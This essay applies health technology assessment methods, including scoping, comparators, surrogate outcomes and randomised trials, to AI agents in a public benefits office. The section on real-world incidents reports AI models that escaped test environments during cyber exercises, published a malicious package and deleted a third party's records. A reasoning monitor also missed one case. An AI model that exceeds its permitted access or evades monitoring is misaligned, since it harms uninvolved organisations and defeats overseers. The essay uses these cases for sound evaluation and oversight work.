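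Since August the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, including models used in agents. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

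An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The table combines the new dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with Stan's dates for the Accord.

| Date | Place | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models |
| 31 December 2026 | US, voluntary | Internal safety team, external auditor, and a roadmap for technical controls |
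| 31 January 2027 | US, voluntary | Minimum internal standards; companies aim to hold a board committee review |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

### What an appraisal body could rely on

If the department were in an EU country, its benefits agent would probably count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The agent calculates awards and drafts decisions, so it seems to fall within the list even though an officer makes the final decision. The European Commission gives two examples of more limited software that falls outside the list, one that uses anonymised data to suggest services and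 pre-fill applications, and one that only identifies who should assess a claim.

The high-risk rules, which will require measures such as risk management, logging and human oversight, don't apply until December 2027. Even then, the provider of a system like this one will normally certify its own compliance. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, while national authorities supervise the others. The department would need to know who built the system and who built its model before it could ask the right office for information.

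An appraisal body could make good use of all this material if it checked the claims in it, as NICE checks those in a company's submission. Test reports from a government institute are good evidence on the hazards the institute tested. The documents that EU law requires model providers to give companies building on their models would help with the specification. But the body could not infer from any of this material that a particular agent, with particular tools and permissions, was safe enough for a particular office. For that, it would have to commission an assessment or wait for a regulator to do one.

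### When tests reached real systems

Several disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how an agent can harm third parties. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a security test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

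In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In all four, the model's task in an exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

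These cases are poor evidence of how often an agent would do harm in a benefits office. The models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the security safeguards that come with the released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that one set of those safeguards would have blocked all three cases it studied in depth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic is assessing its own product here, although METR has agreed to investigate independently.

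The cases are much better evidence about who bears the harm. The company that lost its records had not bought Claude and took no part in the test. An appraisal that counted only effects on the buyer and the people it serves would omit the company's loss.

These cases also weaken the argument for relying on safety tests. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. When Anthropic later recreated elements of the cases, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in one exercise, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the original Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic has since added tests for these situations, but the next failure may arise in one that nobody has thought to test.

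### Rare disasters and average benefit

HTA bodies usually summarise a technology with an average, such as its net benefit (the value of its extra effect minus its extra cost). This works well for harms common enough to count. If a drug gives one patient in fifty a rash, a trial will record the rashes and the average will include them. Harms that are very rare, very large, or likely to happen in many places at once are much harder to include.

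Suppose the benefits agent saves the department £2 million a year, but might one day corrupt a database that other agencies share, at a cost of £500 million. On average the agent is worth having if the yearly chance of this is below 1 in 250. After $n$ independent years of use without such an accident, the highest yearly chance still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

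$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The department would therefore need about 750 accident-free years to show that the agent was worthwhile. It couldn't get them by running the agent in 750 offices for one year, because the offices would all use the same version, which might fail in all of them for the same reason. An analyst can still put a probability into the model, but it will be largely a guess, and the result of the appraisal will depend on it.

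Shared failures cause trouble even when each one is small. Suppose the agent handles $N$ claims a year, makes a mistake on each with probability $p$, and the mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two claims. The expected number of mistakes is $Np$, whatever the correlation, but the variance is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

With 100,000 claims and a 1 per cent error rate, the department should expect 1,000 mistakes a year. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 31, so the total varies little from year to year. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3,150. Most years would be better than average, but an occasional year would bring many thousands of mistakes. The appeals staff could cope with 1,000 wrong decisions every year, but a family waiting for rent money would be in serious trouble if 20,000 others appealed in the same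 month.

Officers make correlated mistakes too, for instance when head office sends them all a badly worded circular, but they differ from one another much more than copies of one agent do. In one of Anthropic's cases, the same model attacked the same wrong target in four separate runs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that any one government official can do only limited harm, whereas an AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

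Some evidence doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones, even before anyone calculates an average. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites a benchmark for web agents that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. An appraisal body that saw only the scores would think the two agents equally bad.

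It would be unreasonable to demand proof that an agent can never cause a disaster, because no agent could meet that standard and keeping the old procedure also has risks. It is more practical to limit the worst loss first and calculate the average afterwards. The benefits agent has no web browser, cannot make payments and sees one household's records at a time, which limits the damage it can do, however badly it behaves. The department could also introduce a new version in one centre before the others. The appraisal body should test such limits for itself, since the models in Anthropic's exercises had internet access when they were not supposed to.

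### The antibiotic precedent

HTA has counted benefits to people other than the patient before. Hospitals keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria become resistant to them more slowly, which means that a company sells very little of a valuable drug. In 2022 England began paying for two such antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime–avibactam, by subscription. Each company receives a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year, however much of the drug hospitals use.

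NICE had to estimate what the drugs were worth to the whole population. Besides the benefit to treated patients, it considered five others:

- sparing harmless bacteria by using a drug with a narrower target
- preventing infections from spreading to other people
- making surgery and chemotherapy safer
- slowing resistance by having a variety of drugs
- keeping an effective drug ready in case resistance suddenly rises

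The payment scheme worked, in that both companies signed contracts and hospitals could keep the drugs in reserve without cutting the companies' income. The valuation was less successful, because academic modellers could quantify only part of the wider benefit. They had little direct evidence, so they relied on laboratory data and experts' estimates, and the committee used its judgement to allow for what the models had left out. When the NHS turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, it replaced the full modelling with a points system, in which a panel scores each drug against set criteria and the score determines a payment band. England is also too small a market to show whether such payments will lead to new antibiotics.

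The last two items on the list may be the most useful for appraising agents. If a government used one model in every department, a single fault could affect them all, so a second supplier might be worth paying for even if its agent was slightly worse. Officers who can still process claims by hand also provide a reserve if the agents fail. An appraisal body could score these effects as the NHS now scores antibiotics, and would then at least have to state how much weight it gave them. Scores would be less suitable for catastrophic harm, because a high mark for convenience could offset a low mark for safety.

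### Approving agents like drugs

One possible solution to the missing regulator is to create one. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system where a company must carry out a minimum of experiments, and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. They doubt that a simple copy of the FDA's system would suit the most advanced AI models. The product is hard to define, and nobody knows enough about some of the possible harms to attach probabilities to them. Harm may also spread from one system or user to others, and responsibility is divided among the companies that develop, adapt and deploy a model.

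The Ada Lovelace Institute is more favourable in *Safe before sale* (2023), its study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It emphasises that the FDA oversees a product throughout its life and that the company must prove its product safe before selling it. The institute wants regulators to examine the safety evidence directly, with help from independent auditors and funding from industry fees. This answers part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection, since a regulator that can reopen its decision doesn't need the product to stay the same. It doesn't supply the missing knowledge about harms, though Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with lighter regulation could help.

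The summer's incidents support both sides. They happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so a regulator that acted only at the point of sale would have been too late. But a company also needs the FDA's permission to begin most trials of a new drug in people. An AI regulator that had inspected the test environments beforehand might have found the open connection.

Licensing also faces political and economic objections. Just Security argues that the US administration could not lawfully have imposed it through the June order without authority from Congress. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing can come to protect established companies from new ones. This danger is real, because a large developer can afford a long approval process more easily than a start-up can. A regulator could reduce it by exempting agents with few permissions and paying for some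 of the tests. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* sees the June order as a start despite its disclaimer, because it provides for a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which mandatory approval would also need.

### Licensing agents like practitioners

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Eric Bressman and colleagues (2025) suggest licensing clinical AI with broad abilities in a similar way to clinicians. They argue that device regulation was designed for narrow tools, and that this kind of AI is more like a clinician. It could earn a licence by passing tests of competence and then working under supervision. The licence would define a scope of practice and need periodic renewal, and a board could restrict or withdraw it.

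Licensing fits a general agent better than drug approval does in some respects. A drug regulator needs to know what a product is for, which is hard to specify for software that thousands of offices use differently. A licensing board decides what work the holder may do and under whose supervision. The permissions in the benefits agent's specification already serve as a scope of practice, and the department could widen them as the agent built up a record.

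The analogy with doctors is weakest on examinations. A newly qualified doctor has also spent years among patients and has an ordinary human sense of what would be outrageous, so examiners don't need to test whether the doctor would break into a neighbouring hospital's computers to finish a task. They would need to test an agent for this, and the disclosures suggest that they could easily fail to think of it. Supervised practice helps more because it takes place in real conditions, but each new model would have to repeat it.

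Suspending an agent's licence might stop work in every office that depends on it, whereas a doctor who loses a licence leaves one vacancy. The threat of suspension deters a doctor personally, but with an agent it has to deter the developer or the employer. At present, responsibility often falls on the people who oversee the agent instead. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025 and found that health agents worked under near-total human oversight. They note that US malpractice law can hold a physician responsible for following a system's harmful advice and also for ignoring its helpful advice. A claims officer who had to approve an agent's drafts could end up in a similar position, so a licence should state what the developer and the employer are responsible for.

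The two approaches address different parts of the problem. A model's ability to break into other organisations' systems matters wherever it is used, so it makes sense for one national regulator to examine that ability before release and for every appraisal body to rely on the result. How much an agent may do unsupervised depends on the office, so a licence with a limited scope suits that question better. Until such a national regulator exists, an appraisal body would be wise to recommend only agents whose permissions keep the worst plausible harm small, even if a more powerful version would save more money on average.

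## Choosing the comparator and the outcomes

An agent that poses little risk may still have little benefit. To assess the benefit, an appraisal body has to decide what the agent is supposed to improve and what to compare it with. HTA bodies decide both before they look at the evidence, by writing a scoping question that specifies the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (often shortened to PICO).

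Under NICE's manual, the scope defines the population as precisely as possible and identifies subgroups for whom the treatment might work differently. NICE would rather list too many comparators at this stage than too few. The outcomes are benefits and harms that matter to patients and their carers. NICE wants people with the condition to help choose them, and favours a "core outcome set", a standard list developed with patients, where a good one exists.

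For the benefits agent, the scope might look like this.

| Part | Entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Population | People making a new claim for housing support at the three centres, with separate results for the self-employed, people who speak little English and people who need help to claim |
| Intervention | The specified version of the agent, with officers who read the evidence and decide every claim |
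| Comparators | The office as it runs now, and the other ways of improving it |
| Outcomes | Correct awards, days until payment, wrongful refusals, claimants who give up, ease of getting a mistake corrected, officers' time, officers' accuracy without the agent, and harm to outsiders |

The population is less obvious than it is for a drug, because the officers use the agent but the results affect the claimants. The claimants are the better choice, with the officers treated as part of the intervention. A developer might prefer to study the officers because their time is easy to measure, but a trial could then count as a success if the officers finished early, even if the claimants waited as long as before.

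### Six possible comparators

The department could compare the agent with:

- officers working as they do now
- officers with a simpler tool, such as a chatbot that drafts letters
- the same agent running on an older or cheaper model
- conventional software, such as an online form that rejects a claim until every document is attached
- a larger number of officers
- leaving the work undone

Leaving the work undone is the right comparator for tasks that nobody does at present, such as rechecking old awards for underpayments, but not for new claims, which the department has to process. An agent might recheck old awards less well than an officer would and still be worth having, because otherwise nobody would recheck them.

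The choice among the other five can reverse the result. In this invented example, the department gets 900 of every 1,000 claims right and on time with the agent, at a cost of £40,000.

| Comparator | Claims right and on time, per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 | Difference the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers as now | 780 | £42,000 | 120 more, £2,000 cheaper |
| Officers with a chatbot | 820 | £41,000 | 80 more, £1,000 cheaper |
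| More officers | 880 | £50,000 | 20 more, £10,000 cheaper |
| Agent on an older model | 890 | £36,000 | 10 more, £4,000 dearer |
| Online form that checks documents | 895 | £33,000 | 5 more, £7,000 dearer |

The agent compares very well with the office's current practice but poorly with the online form. In this example, most of the late decisions were late because documents were missing, and a form can detect missing documents almost as well as an agent can. The department could also use both, but the form would leave the agent less to improve.

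A developer could run an honest trial comparing its agent with overworked officers who have no tools, and report an impressive result. The appraisal body should therefore choose the comparators itself and consult people with a reason to object to a weak one, such as the officers' union or a company that sells online forms.

Hill and colleagues find that studies of medical AI often test a product on old records or against another algorithm. Strong performance in such a study may not show what the product is better than. They advise NICE to explain its choice of comparator when it sets the scope, and to state clearly whether it is comparing, for example, AI-supported care with standard care or existing digital tools, or a redesigned service with the current one. For a triage tool, the useful comparison is with how a clinical team actually sorts patients, given its staffing and other work. The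 choice of comparator can matter even for a narrow product. The value of DERM, the skin-cancer software, depends heavily on how accurately dermatologists judge photographs remotely (teledermatology).

If a trial isn't feasible, Hill and colleagues would accept other designs, as long as the company states what it assumes would have happened without the AI and how it estimated this. The company would also have to link any intermediate effect, such as faster decisions, to later patient outcomes or costs. A body that appraises agents could adopt this advice from the start.

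### When the work and the comparator both change

An agent can change who does which job, whereas a new blood-pressure tablet usually replaces an old one and leaves the rest of the patient's care much the same. Once the benefits agent requests missing documents, officers see only complete files. They may decide those faster, but telephone staff may get more calls from people confused by the automated requests. If claiming becomes easier, more people may claim. Hill and colleagues point to breast screening, where replacing human readers with AI has produced similar trade-offs, such as quicker work at one stage but more investigations later. They conclude that appraising agentic systems often requires comparing whole courses of care. For housing support, that would mean following each claim from the first enquiry to the last appeal.

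Reorganisation also makes it hard to know what caused an improvement. Suppose the department introduces the agent and, in the same month, moves its most experienced officers to the hardest claims. If decisions improve, the agent will get credit for a staffing change that the department could have made without it. A fair comparator would be an office that made the same staffing change but had no agent.

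The comparator may also have changed before the appraisal begins. Canada's Drug Agency, which Hill and colleagues cite, notes that some clinicians already use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval. If half the claims officers already paste letters into a chatbot, an office without AI no longer represents current practice. NICE sensibly accepts an unlicensed treatment as a comparator if it is established practice. Under the same rule, an approved agent would be compared with the officers' existing use of chatbots. Its measured benefit would be smaller, but the department might also gain from bringing the use of AI under some control.

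Another of NICE's rules would work badly for AI agents. NICE does not accept a treatment as a comparator if it has recommended that treatment only under managed access, where the NHS pays for a drug temporarily while researchers collect more evidence. This stops one unproven drug from becoming the standard for judging the next. But public bodies may run AI systems as pilots for years. If an appraisal body ignored every pilot, it might compare each new agent with a way of working that most offices had abandoned.

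Comparators also keep improving during the study. NICE can update a scope if there is a long gap between writing it and starting the evaluation, and it does so again after a period of managed access. Those updates may come too slowly for agents. In a one-year trial, the officers without the agent might get a much better chatbot in month four, and the price of last year's model might halve. The appraisal body could record which tools the comparison offices used each month. It could also run the newest cheap model on a stored set of claims just before the committee meets. That test would not replace the trial, but it would show whether a cheaper option had overtaken the agent.

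### How HTA tests a surrogate outcome

The outcomes in the scope take time to observe. A claimant may discover a mistake months after the award, and an appeal takes months more. Developers will therefore offer surrogate outcomes, quicker measures that stand in for the outcomes people care about. NICE's *International collaboration provides new guidance on the use of surrogate endpoints* gives blood pressure as an example. A company may show that its drug lowers blood pressure and use this to predict fewer strokes and heart attacks.

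The prediction can be badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

HTA bodies therefore look for three kinds of evidence. The weakest is a plausible mechanism, such as the strain that high pressure puts on blood vessels. Better evidence is an association across individuals, meaning that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. The irregular heartbeats met both of these conditions. The best evidence comes from a set of randomised trials that measured both outcomes, and it shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. If $s_i$ is the effect on the surrogate in trial $i$ and $f_i$ is the effect on the final outcome, analysts fit a line such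 as

$$f_i = \alpha + \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect on the final outcome when the surrogate doesn't change, $\beta$ is the extra final effect for each unit of surrogate effect, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the line fails to explain. If $\alpha$ is close to zero and the trials lie close to the line, a new trial that measures only the surrogate supports a reasonable prediction. If they are widely scattered, even a large effect on the surrogate may predict nothing useful. The line may also fail for a new type of drug that works by another route.

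HTA bodies often accept surrogate outcomes that aren't supported by evidence from randomised trials. *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment* (2024) reviewed 47 cancer appraisals that NICE published between February 2022 and May 2023. Eighteen relied on surrogates and discussed 37 of them in total. Evidence from randomised trials supported only 11. So it would be unfair to reject an agent merely because its developer used an imperfect surrogate, but the committee should know how imperfect the surrogate is.

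### Benchmark scores as surrogates

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is the surrogate that developers offer most often. The mechanism is plausible, since a model that reasons better should make fewer mistakes with claims. But many benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a model's small lead on many of the others could be due to chance.

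Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A benchmark that measures reasoning should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do, and less like benchmarks of something else. The benchmarks mostly did not follow this pattern. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two categories as within them. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

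In one question from BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A benefits department therefore couldn't take a good BBQ score as evidence that an agent would treat claimants fairly.

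A more favourable reading of the capability results is that scores agree across subjects because one general ability drives most of them, a possibility Desai and colleagues acknowledge they did not rule out. In that case, a model that does well on almost any hard benchmark will probably also be better at housing claims. This would justify using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but it would not show how many more families would get the right award. Desai and colleagues also tested only tasks with a single exchange, which is not how an agent works.

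A model can score much higher when tested alone than people do when they use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which people used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models alone identified the condition 95 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 83 per cent when patients described the problem in their own words, and to 64 per cent when the information came out over a conversation. People who used the models and then decided for themselves were right only 34 per cent of the time, no better than people without a model.

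Raman and colleagues argue that testers could have found the first 31 points of the fall with a better benchmark, because they can collect realistic conversations. The other 30 points depended on what people did with the advice, so only a study of people could have revealed them. The exact split comes from one trial and may not hold elsewhere. Newer models may also handle vague descriptions better. But the benefits agent also leaves the last step to a person, since an officer reads its draft and then decides.

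The strongest kind of surrogate evidence seems to be missing for agents. It would require a group of trials that each measure both the gain in benchmark score and the gain in a service's final outcomes. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, found 557 studies of medical agents, with evidence mostly from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert reviews. The studies measured effects on clinical work less consistently. Even with enough trials, the relationship between the two gains would need checking again for each generation of models, because developers can train models towards a popular benchmark, which raises the score but may not improve the work.

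### Completed tasks and minutes saved

Task completion is a closer measure of the work than a benchmark score, because an agent that assembles the file and drafts an award has done something the department needs. But an agent can complete a task badly. Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Task Completion*, worked with a company that sells cloud management to study agents that manage cloud computing systems. The agents finished tasks while departing from policy or from the expected checks, and the usual completion measures did not detect this. The study tested only three scenarios, so it can't show how common the problem is.

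A benefits agent might likewise calculate the right award without opening the tax record, because most claimants' earnings hadn't changed. It would appear to have completed nearly every claim, but its awards would be wrong for exactly the people whose earnings had changed. The department could cheaply test completion as a surrogate for accuracy by having auditors decide a random sample of claims afresh. They would then compare the error rate among claims the agent marked complete with the rate among the others. If the two rates were similar, completion would be a useless measure of accuracy.

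Minutes saved are a less direct measure of benefit to claimants. Hill and colleagues explain that staff may spread the time thinly over other tasks, in which case the service may neither save money nor improve. If 30 officers each save 12 minutes a day, the total is six hours, nearly a full day's work for one person, but no officer has six free hours. To benefit, the department would have to give each officer more claims or move someone to another job. Even then, claimants wouldn't be paid sooner if the main delay was waiting for landlords to confirm tenancies.

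Hill and colleagues doubt that developers can settle this, because each service will use the time differently. The department should therefore have to say how it will use the time, and the trial should measure whether that plan worked. For example, if the plan is to clear the backlog, the outcome to measure is the number of days until payment.

Staff opinion is also a weak substitute. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers thought well of notes written with a language model's help and reconsidered their diagnoses because of the model, but did not get better at choosing which patients to test.

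### Outcomes that an average hides

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a position paper by Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but fell short in use. One is a tenant-screening score that obscured disparities by race and for people with housing vouchers. Another is a health programme that used past costs as a measure of need and enrolled too few Black patients. The cases illustrate what can go wrong, but because they were chosen as failures, they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

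An average can improve while a minority does much worse. Suppose the benefits agent cuts the share of wrong awards from 10 to 6 per cent. If one claimant in ten is self-employed, the error rate could be 24 per cent for the self-employed and 4 per cent for everyone else. The scope should name the groups before anyone collects data, so that the trial can be made large enough to detect such a difference.

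Claimants also need to be able to contest a decision. The number of appeals measures this poorly, because appeals could fall when the department makes fewer mistakes or when its letters no longer explain the reasons clearly enough to challenge. It would be better to measure, for decisions known to be wrong, how many claimants notice the error, how many reach an officer with power to change the decision, and how long the correction takes. The known errors could come from the one claim in twenty that a second officer decides without seeing the agent's draft. The agent's own explanation can't prove that the department followed the proper procedure because, as Mondal and Bhardwaj point out, a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

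Finally, officers may lose the skill to do the work themselves. The department relies on that skill when they check the agent's drafts and whenever the agent is unavailable. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what people can do without help after a period of using AI. The department could give officers a set of claims to decide unaided before the trial and a similar set a year later, and do the same in offices without the agent. If $A$ is accuracy in the offices with the agent and $B$ is accuracy in the others, the loss of skill due to the agent is roughly

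$$(B_{\text{later}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (A_{\text{later}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

If unaided accuracy fell from 92 to 85 per cent among staff who had worked with the agent and from 92 to 91 per cent among those who had not, the loss attributable to the agent would be six percentage points. New recruits need a separate test, because someone who has always had the agent may never acquire the skill.

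### Why there is no QALY for office work

A health committee can often combine a treatment's measured outcomes into quality-adjusted life years. Almost any treatment aims to make people live longer or feel better, so the committee can use this unit to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. General agents have no such shared aim. One corrects housing awards, another repairs software and a third summarises planning objections, and there is no natural common unit for comparing the value of their work.

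Even economic evaluations of medical AI often don't use QALYs. Voets, Veltman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found 20 evaluations published between 2016 and early 2021. Eight mainly compared costs, and only three used QALYs. An agent that helps with paperwork affects health much less directly than the image-reading software that dominated those studies.

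Money is the obvious alternative, but it suits outcomes that have a price, such as an hour of an officer's time, better than those that don't, such as a family's chance to challenge a wrongful refusal. A general wellbeing scale would cover more of what matters, but it might not detect a change as small as a payment arriving a week sooner.

Within one service, a narrower unit could work. The department might count each claim decided correctly and on time as one point and subtract points for serious mistakes. The result could then depend on the weights. If an agent produced 50 more correct, timely decisions and five more wrongful refusals, it would be ahead by 10 points if each refusal subtracted eight, and behind by 10 if each subtracted twelve. Officials should therefore set the weights before seeing the results. Claimants and the public could help, much as surveys of the public help to set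 the weights in QALYs.

Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that a decision may need a single score, but warn that adding outcomes together hides them. The department should therefore publish the separate results beside the total, and could refuse any agent that made a named group of claimants clearly worse off, whatever its score. A single score would let the department compare the agent with the online form or with more officers, but the government couldn't use it to choose between an agent for housing claims and one for planning applications.

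## Measuring whether the agent does better than the alternative

Once the department has settled the scope, it has to estimate the agent's comparative effectiveness, which is how much better or worse outcomes are with the agent in ordinary use than they would have been under the comparator. Each claimant receives only one decision, so the department cannot observe what the other procedure would have done for the same person. It has to infer this from other claimants, and much of the difficulty is finding people who are similar enough.

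### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The easiest comparison is with last year's claims, which the department already has on file. A trial in Colorado shows how this can go wrong. When a former employer disputes a claim for unemployment insurance, an official called an adjudicator may send both sides follow-up questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Eight adjudicators worked through old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. The researchers assigned each claim to four of them, two with the tool and two without. The state's quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

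The tool did well by the usual standards: all eight adjudicators called it useful, and reviewers preferred its unedited questions to those the state had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, against 31 per cent for the originals. But adjudicators working without the tool during the trial also wrote questions that reviewers preferred to the originals, by 56 per cent to 26. Reviewers had no clear preference between what adjudicators wrote with the tool and what they wrote without it, and the average saving of four seconds per claim could easily have been chance.

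The unaided adjudicators may have done so well because they were better than average, because they had no backlog, or because they took more care when researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). In each case, a comparison with the old files would have made the tool look responsible for an improvement it didn't cause. However, the trial is too small to rule out that the tool is useful. The tool used a small open model that could run inside the state's system, and it seemed to help two adjudicators whose unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'.

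Asking staff how much time they saved is no more reliable. The UK government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for three months in late 2024. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*, but Microsoft itself notes that the results are self-reported.

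The Department for Business and Trade, which took part, also ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The study found that Copilot saved most users time but found no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Some tasks took longer. Staff made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. This evaluation had weaknesses too, since most of the 1,000 licences went to volunteers and only about 300 people let the department analyse their data.

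People can even be wrong about whether AI saved them time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Even a large pilot needs a comparison group. More than 10,000 people asked an assistant for the UK government's website 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Pilots of that size can measure accuracy and speed well. To show that the assistant is better than the ordinary website, researchers would also have to send some users to that website.

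### Randomising claims, officers or offices

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If a lottery decides which claims get the agent, the two groups initially differ only by chance, and they share the same backlog, rules and scrutiny from researchers. The department still has to decide what to randomise.

A trial could assign each claim, as it arrives, to be decided with or without the agent. With 100,000 claims a year, the groups would soon be large enough to reveal quite small differences. But the same officers would handle both groups, and what they learned from the agent's drafts would affect how they decided claims without it. This contamination usually makes the agent's effect look smaller than it is.

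An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows a related problem and is one of the few randomised trials of an agent doing real work. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of agents in health care and found mostly simulations and laboratory work, as Fan and colleagues did.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 Alibaba customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. A lottery assigned the workers to two groups. In one group, an AI agent answered standard questions while a worker supervised it and took over when necessary, and the worker answered all other questions. In the control group, workers answered every question themselves.

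| Type of chat | Share of chats | Change in length | Change in rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 5.8% | 16.8% shorter | 0.41 lower |
| Other questions | 94.2% | 1.8% shorter | 0.09 higher |
| All chats | 100% | 3.2% shorter | No significant change |

The other chats improved even though the agent had no part in them, apparently because workers with fewer standard questions to answer switched away from their other customers less often. If Alibaba had randomised chats, every worker would have had the agent's help and the trial would have missed this benefit. The average for all chats would also have hidden the fall in ratings for standard questions.

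Wang and colleagues then compared chats that workers took over from the agent with similar chats in the control group. When the agent had reached the limit of its abilities, ratings were about the same as in the control group. When software had alerted the worker to a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower and more customers came back with the same problem. These results are less certain than the main ones because customers did not become frustrated at random, so the researchers had to find matching chats in the control group.

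Randomising staff reduces contamination between the groups but doesn't eliminate it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Half the clinicians had an assistant that read the record as they wrote it and flagged possible errors. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Clinicians in the same building could still swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

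The assistant improved the clinical notes. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A trial that measured only the notes would have been a clear success, although patients may have gained little.

Randomising whole offices limits contamination further but wastes much of the sample, because claims in one office share managers, habits and a local housing market. If each office handles $m$ claims, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the trial needs more claims than one that randomises individual claims, by a factor of

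$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

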